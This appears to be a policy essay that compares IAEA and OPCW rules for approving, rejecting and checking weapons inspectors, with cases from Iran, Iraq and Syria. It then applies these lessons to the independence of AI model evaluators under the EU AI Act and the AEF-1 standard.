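A leader's ambitions can also weaken his independence. The convention limits the OPCW's director-general to two terms, so in his second he no longer has to please governments to be reappointed. The IAEA Statute has no such limit, and a term limit would not protect the independence of a leader who wants a different job. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was staying in his post while campaigning to become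 UN secretary-general. Member states had urged candidates with UN jobs to consider suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest.

Grossi needed the support of the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto a candidate. One of them, the United States, was at war with Iran, whose nuclear programme his agency inspects. His candidacy may not have changed what he reported on Iran, but Iran had good reason to doubt that. A rule requiring him to step aside during the campaign would have removed that doubt, but it would also have left the agency under a temporary head during a war over a nuclear programme.

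## Can the inspected state reject an inspector?

States under IAEA inspection can decide which of the agency's inspectors to admit, and Iran has turned away dozens. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar power over OPCW inspectors, with tighter limits on when they can use it. In both systems, states exercise this power through designation, the procedure that entitles a named inspector to inspect in a given state. Designation normally comes well before any visit, and an inspector may be designated for some countries and not for others.

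### How the IAEA designates an inspector

The basic rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is the template for the safeguards agreements that countries without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ("Safeguards" here are the agency's checks on nuclear material.)

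Under paragraph 85, the director general writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of the official he proposes as an inspector. The state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, he may designate the official, and he informs the state when he does. Paragraph 86 requires the state to grant any necessary visa as quickly as possible, but sets no deadline.

Paragraph 85 does not cover a state that never replies. Paragraph 9 requires the agency to "secure the consent of the State", so silence can hardly count as acceptance. A state could therefore miss its deadline and keep an inspector out without formally rejecting her. The template makes one exception, for new agreements. The agency needs inspectors at once to check a country's first inventory of nuclear material, so it designates them temporarily if it can't complete the procedure within 30 days.

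Paragraph 9 also lets a state object to an inspector without giving a reason, either when the agency proposes her or at any time after her designation. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which considers it "with a view to appropriate action". INFCIRC/153 does not specify how many refusals would trigger a referral, and it leaves the choice of action to the Board.

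The same paragraph obliges the state to ensure that inspectors can do their work effectively. A state that used its right of objection to reject every capable inspector would arguably break this obligation, and the Board would have to judge whether it had. The Board's strongest remedy is in paragraph 19, which lets it report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons.

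### Three months of silence

A state that has accepted the Additional Protocol on top of its basic agreement cannot block an inspector by failing to reply. Under Article 11 of the model text (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the director general tells the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector. She counts as designated unless the state rejects her within three months of receiving this notification.

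The article also sets the date of receipt at seven days after the agency sends the notification by registered mail. If the agency posts the letter on 1 March, it counts as received on 8 March, and the state has until 8 June to reject the inspector. The state cannot gain time by claiming that the letter got lost. Article 12 gives the state one month to issue a visa after the agency asks for one. The visa must be valid for at least a year and, where necessary, allow repeated entries.

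The state gets more time to decide than under INFCIRC/153 but can no longer block an inspector by doing nothing. The rule also saves the IAEA a good deal of correspondence, because it doesn't have to chase states for replies. The agency drew conclusions about 179 states last year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Article 11 leaves the right to object later in place. The protocol prevails over the basic agreement where the two conflict, but Article 11 covers only the initial acceptance, so there is no conflict and paragraph 9 still applies. The American government read its own agreements this way. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains that three months of silence would count as acceptance, but that the United States could still withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later.

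### The OPCW's list

Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW proposes its inspectors to all member states together. Within 30 days of the convention's entry into force in 1997, the organisation's staff had to send every member a list of proposed inspectors with details of their backgrounds. New inspectors go through the same procedure.

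Each state must acknowledge the list of inspectors immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing. It is supposed to confirm each inspector it accepts, but any it does not reject count as designated anyway. The 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, so a government could delay them by not replying, although this would breach its duty to acknowledge the list immediately. The Additional Protocol's seven-day rule avoids this problem.

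A rejected inspector may not work in that state or in any place under its control, but she can still inspect elsewhere. If one member state has a facility on another's territory, both states must have accepted everyone on the team that inspects it.

A state may also object to an inspector after she has been designated, with or without a reason. The objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. When the OPCW notifies a state of an inspection, it names the team, and the state must acknowledge the notification within an hour. Once notified, the state may not seek to remove anyone on the team, so it can't wait to see who is coming and then exclude a particular inspector.

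States must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If rejections leave too few, or otherwise hamper the organisation's work, the director-general must refer the matter to the Executive Council. This wording is broad enough to cover a state that accepts plenty of inspectors but rejects the best ones. Like INFCIRC/153, the designation rules do not specify what the governments on the council should then do.

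### An objection on day 0 and a notice on day 10

In a hypothetical case, the OPCW receives a state's written objection on day 0 to an inspector the state had previously accepted. On day 10 the OPCW notifies the state that a team including her will inspect a pesticide plant, and on day 13 the team arrives.

She may take part. The objection does not take effect until day 30, so she is still designated when the notice goes out, and once it has gone out the state may not seek her removal. From day 30 the OPCW can't send her to that country again unless the state withdraws its objection.

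The answer would be less clear if the notice came on day 28 and the team arrived on day 32. Only designated inspectors may carry out inspections, which suggests she would have to stay at home. But under the annex, the right to object is subject to the ban on removing inspectors named in a notice, which suggests she could go. The OPCW can avoid the dispute by leaving anyone whose designation is about to end off the team.

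Under INFCIRC/153, the inspector in the original example would almost certainly miss the inspection. When a state asks the director general to withdraw a designation, paragraph 85 requires him to inform the state of the withdrawal immediately, with no 30-day wait. By day 10 the agency should already have been looking for a substitute.

The state could even have waited to object until it received notice of an inspection. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. The notice includes the inspectors' names, and INFCIRC/153 contains no rule against objecting after reading them. The agency can reduce the risk of a late objection by carrying out some routine inspections without notice, as paragraph 84 allows.

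| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a proposed inspector | 30 days; three months under the Additional Protocol | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list |
| Effect of silence | No acceptance; acceptance under the Additional Protocol | Acceptance |
| Objection after designation | At any time, with no waiting period | At any time, effective after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | No rule against it | Not allowed for that inspection |
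| Reasons | Not required | Optional |
| Body that considers obstructive refusals | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

A state can permanently exclude an OPCW inspector by objecting and waiting 30 days for the objection to take effect. The delay therefore protects inspections better than it protects inspectors.

### Iran's objections in 2007, 2010 and 2023

Iran provided the best-known test of the IAEA's rules. On 17 January 2007 it told the agency that it would not approve ten inspectors proposed to replace people who had left, and that it objected to 38 others it had previously accepted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007) gives neither a reason nor the inspectors' nationalities. Iran was probably retaliating against the Security Council, which had imposed sanctions and ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment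 25 days earlier.

The agency expressed regret and asked Iran to reconsider. It warned that the decision would reduce its flexibility and make its use of resources less efficient. A month later, Iran had not replied.

Losing the inspectors seems to have done limited damage. Fleming (2007), in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, said the agency had enough inspectors left to do its work. In February the agency could still confirm that Iran had not diverted any of its declared nuclear material. It could not rule out secret nuclear activities, but it attributed this to unanswered questions and Iran's failure to apply the Additional Protocol, and did not mention the lost inspectors.

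In 2010 Iran objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, and this time it gave a reason. It said that their reporting on its nuclear programme was incorrect, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010). Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said he had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality, and again asked Iran to reconsider its earlier objection to 38 inspectors. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that every member state had the right to withdraw a designation, and that Iran had accepted more than 150 other inspectors.

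This case involved far fewer people than the one in 2007 but is more worrying, because Iran rejected the two inspectors over what they had reported. They may have made a mistake, but Iran could have shown its evidence and asked the Board to consider the disputed findings, as INFCIRC/153 allows. Removing the inspectors did nothing to correct any error, and it warned their colleagues that they could be rejected too if they reported something Iran disliked.

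On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors with rare expertise in enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or, if taken much further, in weapons. It had recently removed another experienced inspector. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had by then removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country.

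The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that the inspectors were French and German (*IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of abusing the IAEA's Board for political purposes. He cited Article 9 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 9 of the template.

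World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* reports that two days before the withdrawals, Britain, France and Germany announced they would keep sanctions on Iran that were due to end in October. More than 60 IAEA members had also jointly criticised Iran's lack of cooperation. Kanaani was therefore complaining about governments, and he did not accuse the inspectors of anything. If Iran rejected the inspectors because of their nationality, it treated them as representatives of their governments.

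Grossi called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran had rejected many more inspectors in 2007, so if anything was unprecedented, it may have been the loss of expertise. France and Germany are among the few countries that enrich uranium, so their nationals are more likely than most to understand an enrichment plant. A state that excludes inspectors from a few hostile countries can remove much of the agency's specialist knowledge.

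In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. The same month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Grossi that Iran's position would not change. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the withdrawals directly and seriously affected the agency's work, especially at enrichment plants. A later assessment, summarised by NonPro Archive (2025), lists the loss of experienced inspectors among the obstacles to confirming that Iran's programme was peaceful. However, the agency has a strong interest in complaining, and it is unclear which checks became less reliable or by how much.

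Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol on any of these three occasions. It applied the protocol only from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021. The protocol would probably have made little difference, because it helps the agency when a state does not reply, and Iran openly rejected the agency's inspectors.

Other states may have rejected inspectors too. Fleming said the details of designation are confidential between the agency and the country concerned, so outsiders mostly learn of an objection only if one of them discloses it. Iran's case shows how a state in a bitter dispute with the agency uses its power to reject inspectors, but it is a poor guide to how often other states do so or why.

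### Inspectors' access to Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. By the end of the month the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency (IAEA, 2025). Iran complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to AFP's *IAEA inspectors in Iran to restart inspection* (2025). The first team of inspectors returned in late August.

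On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi described the agreement only in general terms because the document was not public. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* reported that Grossi welcomed this but said the agency needed more cooperation to regain its earlier level of access.

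A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further American and Israeli strikes on nuclear sites. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. By mid-November inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station, where they had last been in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material.

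The agency does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. It estimates this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his inspectors had for many months been available to return. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

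Gharibabadi also said that the agency probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. The agency has its own reason to visit, since it needs to find the uranium, but his concern has some basis. An inspector's description of a collapsed tunnel would be useful to anyone planning another strike, and her findings could reach the Board, where the United States has a seat.

Choosing the inspectors would not solve this problem, because even a neutral inspector would have to describe the damage. Experienced inspectors on Iran's approved list also do not help the agency if none of them can reach the sites. Iran's agreement allows it to reject individual inspectors, but Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to give the agency access. Iran says it is still meeting its obligations.

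### Should a state be able to object?

Espionage is the best reason for a right to object to inspectors. It has happened before, when American agents served on UNSCOM's teams in Iraq. A government may learn from a secret source that an inspector works for a foreign intelligence service, but be unable to prove it without exposing the source. It can still keep the inspector out, because it doesn't have to give a reason.

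Inspectors' immunity strengthens this argument. While an OPCW inspector is in the country, the authorities may not arrest her or seize her papers, because the convention gives her much the same protection as a diplomat. Governments accept such protection for foreign diplomats partly because they can expel any of them without explanation. If a state could never reject an inspector, she would be harder to remove than an ambassador.

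A state may also have good reason to think an inspector is biased, for example because she campaigned against its government before joining the agency. The agency might be slow to admit this. If it has someone equally skilled, it loses little by sending a substitute, and a state that has accepted every member of the team will find it harder to dismiss the findings by claiming the team was hostile.

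The argument from sovereignty is partly practical. Governments let foreigners into their most sensitive plants more readily if they have some say over who comes. If they have no legal way to object, they may force inspectors out. Iraq had no right to choose UNSCOM's inspectors, but in November 1997 it expelled the American ones. The commission withdrew most of the others in protest, and inspections stopped for about a week, until the Americans could return with them. Letting Iraq object formally and replacing the Americans would have been less disruptive, but it would also have given Iraq what it wanted.

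One objection is that the arrangement gives the inspected state power over its inspectors. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, puts paragraph 85 under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". A state that is hiding something gains most by rejecting the inspectors most likely to find it, while a state that fears spies would reject suspects regardless of their skill as inspectors. The agency may struggle to tell these motives apart because a state doesn't have to give reasons for a rejection.

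A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm this could do. Imagine that an agency has 12 inspectors for a country. Four of them would notice a suspicious change to a plant's pipework on 80% of visits, and the other eight on 50%. If the agency sends one inspector, chosen at random, on each of three visits, the average chance of noticing the change on any visit is 60%. The chance that all three visits miss it is:

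0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

If the state rejects the four best inspectors, the chance of noticing the change falls to 50% per visit, and the chance of missing it all three times rises to:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The state has nearly doubled its chance of hiding the change, although two-thirds of the inspectors remain and the agency has not had to cancel a visit. A Board that checked only whether enough inspectors were left would see no problem.

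The remaining inspectors may also become more cautious. After 2010, anyone inspecting Iran knew that a critical report could end their work there. There is no public evidence that an inspector softened a report for this reason, but such softening would be hard to detect. An AI developer that could veto individual testers would put them under the same pressure.

The agencies can recover some of the lost expertise. An inspector barred from one country can still study its records, samples or satellite images at headquarters, and she can train her replacement. This helps less at an enrichment plant, where an experienced inspector may notice on the spot that something has moved or that a technician's explanation makes no sense. If her colleagues don't recognise such evidence, they can't bring it back for her to study.

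It seems reasonable to let a state reject an inspector when the agency first proposes her. She usually has no experience of the country's plants, so the agency loses little. The state also hasn't seen any of her reports, so it can't be punishing her for one. The right to remove her later is harder to defend because a state can use it against the inspectors who have learned most. But without that right, a state would have no lawful response if it discovered after several years that an inspector was a spy.

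The OPCW's rules are a better compromise than the IAEA's. A 30-day delay and a ban on removing inspectors after notice of an inspection prevent the most blatant abuse. They are a small burden on the state, because its officials may accompany an inspector throughout her visit. But these rules would only have postponed Iran's removal of the enrichment experts in 2023. A limit on how many experienced inspectors a state could remove in one year would have done more to protect the agency's expertise. The IAEA could not impose such a limit alone, because each safeguards agreement is a separate treaty that it can amend only with the state's consent.

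## How do weapons inspectors check what the inspected party gives them?

Even after a state accepts an inspector, she needs help from the people she inspects. At a nuclear plant, the operator's staff move heavy containers, run the cranes, take many of the samples and escort her for safety. The IAEA's 2014 guide for governments on supporting inspections warns that equipment failure, such as a broken crane, can seriously affect whether an inspection meets its goals. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW lets inspectors operate a plant, so an inspector who wants to see a valve opened must ask the staff to open it. An AI tester who gets her model checkpoint and tools from the developer is in a similar position, but the weapons inspectorates have detailed procedures for checking what they receive.

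At a chemical site, the host's representatives may watch everything the inspectors do. India's National Authority CWC cites a law that requires an enforcement officer to accompany each inspection team and clear up ambiguities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host also takes photographs for the inspectors. The inspectors decide whether each photograph shows what they asked for, have it retaken if not, and keep a copy.

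### Checking a state's accounts

The IAEA starts with the state's own figures. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA template for safeguards agreements, requires states to record the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in each defined area, and to keep the records for at least five years. Inspectors check the state's reports against these records, and the records against the material itself. They then work out whether anything is missing:

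material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and ends with 1,015 kg. It cannot account for 5 kg. All measurements contain some error, so nothing may be missing if the combined error could be as large as 8 kg, but the plant has to explain the shortfall if the error could be no more than 2 kg. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

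An operator could invent figures that add up perfectly, so inspectors also choose items at random and measure them. In another hypothetical case, five of a plant's 100 drums contain sand instead of uranium. An inspector who checks 20 drums has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five, and if she checks 40, the chance is 93%. The operator can't steer her away from the false drums because it doesn't know which ones she will choose.

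An inspector can quickly expose such a crude deception with her own instruments. A handheld detector picks up the gamma rays that uranium emits. Spent reactor fuel glows under water, and the pattern of light, seen from directly above the rods, distinguishes a used fuel assembly from an object that contains no fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Operators of some plants also have to submit their figures before they know whether an inspector is coming. The operator sends its latest figures, usually daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, with a time stamp and a digital signature. It then keeps the listed items on site for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. The agency picks inspection dates at random and typically gives less than 24 or 48 hours' notice. An operator that entered a false figure could not correct it unnoticed after learning of the visit.

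### Seals and cameras

Inspectors do not have time to measure everything again on each visit, so they seal containers they have already checked. The IAEA's most common seal is a metal cap that closes a loop of wire. The inside of each cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which the agency photographs before using the seal. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photograph to check that nobody has swapped it for a copy. The agency's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reports that inspectors removed and verified almost 20,000 seals in 2009. The agency also had 1,133 surveillance cameras in use.

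A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but it cannot stop them. The inspector also has to examine the wire and the container, because a thief could cut through the back and weld it shut again. For some containers, the agency uses a laser to map the dents and cracks in the surface, which a repair would change.

Cameras depend on the operator for light and usually for power. If the lights fail, the recording becomes inconclusive, so the agency has developed battery-powered lamps as a backup. A state can also remove the cameras, as Iran did in June 2022 when it took down 27 that it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal. The agency later said that it could no longer establish how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made since then.

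### Equipment shared with the operator

In highly automated plants, the agency and the operator sometimes use the same measuring instruments. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains that sharing can save money and reduce radiation exposure. It can also make cheating easier, because the operator learns how the instruments perform and may see their readings. Tolk worked at Sandia, an American national laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.

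The agency treats its partner in such an arrangement as a possible adversary. Before the agency approves the equipment, experts look for ways to defeat it. They assume that the adversary has a government's resources, knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can practise on an identical machine.

Authentication protects the equipment and its data. The agency encloses the instrument, including its sensors and cables, in a case that shows any attempt to open it. Neither party may open the case without agency staff present, and the agency installs all software updates. Inside the case, the electronics use a secret key to calculate a code for each reading and the time it was taken. Without the key, no one could produce a matching code for an altered reading or for last month's reading presented as a new one. The instrument has to add the code before the data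 reach any cable or computer that the operator could tamper with.

The operator must also declare its figures before it sees the agency's data. Suppose a container holds 100 kg of uranium and the shared instrument, through ordinary error, reads 98.5 kg. An operator that saw the reading first could declare 98.5 kg and remove the other 1.5 kg. Its declaration would then match both the agency's reading and what was left in the container.

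These measures cannot guarantee that the sensor measured the right thing. Tolk and Zendel point out that a cheat could place a radiation source or shielding near the sensor to distort its reading, and the distorted reading would still carry a valid code. They also write that, without adequate authentication, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when people ask whether anyone has ever tampered with IAEA data.

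Inspectors also use some instruments that belong entirely to the plant, such as one that measures plutonium in solution. They can test these instruments with samples whose content the agency already knows. A rigged instrument might detect the test sample and measure only that one correctly, so it is safer to also send duplicates of some ordinary samples to a laboratory.

### One sample of uranium powder

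Laboratory analysis can reveal cheating that is too subtle for portable detectors. A plant with 1,000 drums, each declared to hold 20 kg of uranium, could hide the loss of 100 kg by overstating the uranium content of every drum by 0.5%. A portable detector could easily miss a difference that small, but the agency's laboratory can measure uranium content to within about 0.1%.

The table follows a sample from one of these drums.

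| Stage | Who handles the sample | What would reveal a substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drum | Nobody yet; the inspector picks a drum from the operator's list | She chooses at random and checks the drum's number |
| Filling the vial | Usually a plant worker | The inspector watches, and can compare the laboratory's result with her own measurement of the drum |
| Sealing the vial | The inspector | Nobody can reach the vial without cutting open its plastic container, which has a unique swirl pattern |
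| Transport | Plant staff and a carrier | The laboratory compares the pattern with a stored picture |
| Analysis | Chemists at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, or at an approved national laboratory | Repeat measurements expose many errors, though not an earlier substitution |
| Evaluation | IAEA analysts | They compare the result with the operator's figures |

The sample is most vulnerable before the inspector seals it. A worker could scoop the powder from a layer of good material on top of a drum of poor material, and the seal would then protect a misleading sample on its way to Austria. INFCIRC/153 entitles the inspector to check that the plant's procedure produces representative samples. She could ask the worker to mix the powder first or take some from several depths.

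### Material that never appears in the accounts

The IAEA's best-known failure came from checking only what a state had declared. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the declared material was there. But routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 cover only certain agreed points in a plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site.

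The agency has since gained wider access in many countries through the Additional Protocol, and in 1996 it began collecting dust samples. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* says inspectors bring a packaged kit and wipe surfaces with a cloth themselves, so at ordinary sites they don't need a plant worker to take the sample. Staff at an agency laboratory replace the sample's origin with a code and send portions to other laboratories, so the chemists there don't know which country it came from. A single uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 10 billion atoms, enough to show whether the uranium was enriched.

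In 2003, inspectors used swipe samples to expose a false statement by Iran. Iran had said it tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran without nuclear material. It extensively renovated the building before inspectors took samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had used uranium in the tests. The agency later traced most of the highly enriched particles to second-hand parts from abroad. Swipe samples can therefore disprove a declaration without establishing what happened.

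### Chemical samples

OPCW inspectors bring their own equipment, chosen from a list that the organisation's member states approve. The organisation's staff store and calibrate each item and protect it against tampering. The host may examine the equipment on arrival and refuse anything that doesn't match the approved description. The examination protects a company from hidden recording devices and makes it harder for the host to claim later that the instruments were faulty.

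The host's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, though inspectors may take them if both sides agree in advance. Staff do it partly for safety, because they know which pipes are hot or under pressure. The host may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result.

The inspectors analyse the sample on site where possible. They usually separate its ingredients and compare each one with a library of known chemicals. They can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the convention, which helps the company keep its recipes secret. They can also ask the plant's staff to help, or to do the analysis while the inspectors watch, but then the inspectors have to look out for false settings as well as a switched sample.

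If the inspectors need a second opinion, they can send the sample to OPCW-designated laboratories. To qualify, a laboratory has to do well in regular tests on identifying chemicals in unfamiliar mixtures. The convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse each sample sent off site. The director-general chooses them, and the OPCW must account for the whole sample, including any unused portion.

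If two laboratories test portions of the same sample and only one finds a nerve agent, one of them may have made a mistake or someone may have tampered with a portion. If they agree, a mistake by either is unlikely. But both would give the same wrong answer if a plant worker had filled the original bottle from the wrong tank, because comparing their results can reveal only problems that arose after the sample was split.

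### Samples from Khan Shaykhun

In April 2017 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The town was too dangerous for the OPCW's investigators to visit. They watched doctors outside Syria take samples from survivors, but relied on other people for soil and other material from the scene, so they could not verify the full chain of custody for that material (the record of everyone who had handled it).

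The investigators concluded that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar nerve agent. Their evidence came from several sources, which made fabrication less likely. Samples from survivors showed exposure, and designated laboratories found sarin in material from the scene. Syria's government, which denied responsibility, also handed over samples that contained sarin.

Later that year, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW compared impurities in the sarin with those in a chemical from Syria's declared stockpile. It found that the sarin had most likely been made with that chemical and held the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected the findings, partly because the inspectors had not collected the samples at the scene themselves. The chemical evidence was strong, but laboratory results could not fully answer that objection.

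### What inspectors must take on trust

Inspectors can safely rely on what an operator gives them when they would be likely to notice if it were false or faulty. An inspector can put a known weight on the plant's scale, retake a photograph or send a duplicate sample to a laboratory. She can also test some claims that sound like excuses. If a manager says a room is too radioactive to enter, she may be able to take a reading at the door.

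An inspector has more trouble checking claims about the past or about things she hasn't seen. If the plant manager says the plant stopped for three days in March because a pump failed, she can check the repair log, but the manager may have written it. She cannot tell from the plant's records alone whether they are complete. If a crane breaks on the morning of her visit, she can see that it does not move but may not be able to tell whether someone disabled it.

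OPCW inspectors must list unresolved questions in their report and may record any refusal to answer. If doubts remain after the director-general has asked the state to explain, he must inform the Executive Council. The IAEA's director general must tell the Board about any arrangement for extended limits on inspectors' access in unusual circumstances. The Board can report a state to the Security Council without proof that any material has gone missing.

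## Which inspectorate rules would work for AI testers?

The IAEA and the OPCW have had decades to refine their rules on who may inspect. AI evaluators wrote most of their rules after 2023, mainly for evaluators outside government, such as charities, universities and private firms. AISI and CAISI could borrow from both sets of rules, but some of the inspectorates' rules would not help AI testing, and a few would make it worse.

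### European rules for appointed experts

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an inspectorate's staff rules. Article 68 creates a panel of scientists to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Much like inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, they may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each member must also publish a declaration of interests.

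Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint panel members or other experts to evaluate a model. The other experts must meet the panel's conditions on expertise and independence, but Article 92 does not require them to publish a declaration of interests, as panel members must. Outside experts could arguably keep their interests private unless the Commission required publication in their contracts.

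The Act does not define independence. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for a European standards body, interprets the condition as independence from industry in general. Under that interpretation, it is still unclear whether a researcher who left a developer last month would qualify.

The European Commission is working on more detailed criteria for the outside evaluators that developers use to meet their own duties under the Act. According to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Office plans to score evaluators on their skills and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying how it would score financial and management independence, which are probably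 the hardest to judge from outside.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that METR, RAND and SecureBio were also founding members and that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

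According to Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, evaluators need at least the freedom to send a model any questions they like, and enough time and computing power. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish a policy for handling them.

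The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets firmer terms on payment for evaluators who work inside companies. Under these terms, evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the developer. They should keep full editorial control, and their funding should be secure even if their conclusions are unflattering.

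These terms still allow a good deal of money from the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits paid evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, though Transluce had not done any when it last updated the policy. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers but makes heavy use of free access to those developers' models.

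### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if BP and Shell backed the groups that assessed them. His argument concerns independence in appearance, and he does not claim that anyone distorted a result.

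When people involved with the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard, he criticised it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that its employment question covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer a week earlier, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

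He cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job. He also cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which an evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, and the standard would only require the evaluator to disclose OpenAI's stake. The closest real case is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026, though nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing drug maker may discuss the affected recommendations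 but may not vote on them.

It is unclear whether the forum has replied publicly to the second article. Its members could argue that AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts is broader than the checklist. METR did disclose the job talks with Anthropic, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosure. But the evaluator still took part, whereas American law would have required a CAISI employee negotiating with Anthropic to step aside. Bak-Coleman is therefore right that the checklist is too narrow, and CAISI would lower its own standard by relying on it alone.

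### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators had no uniform rules and much less power than the companies. Several groups published proposals that year to address these problems, nearly all for private evaluators.

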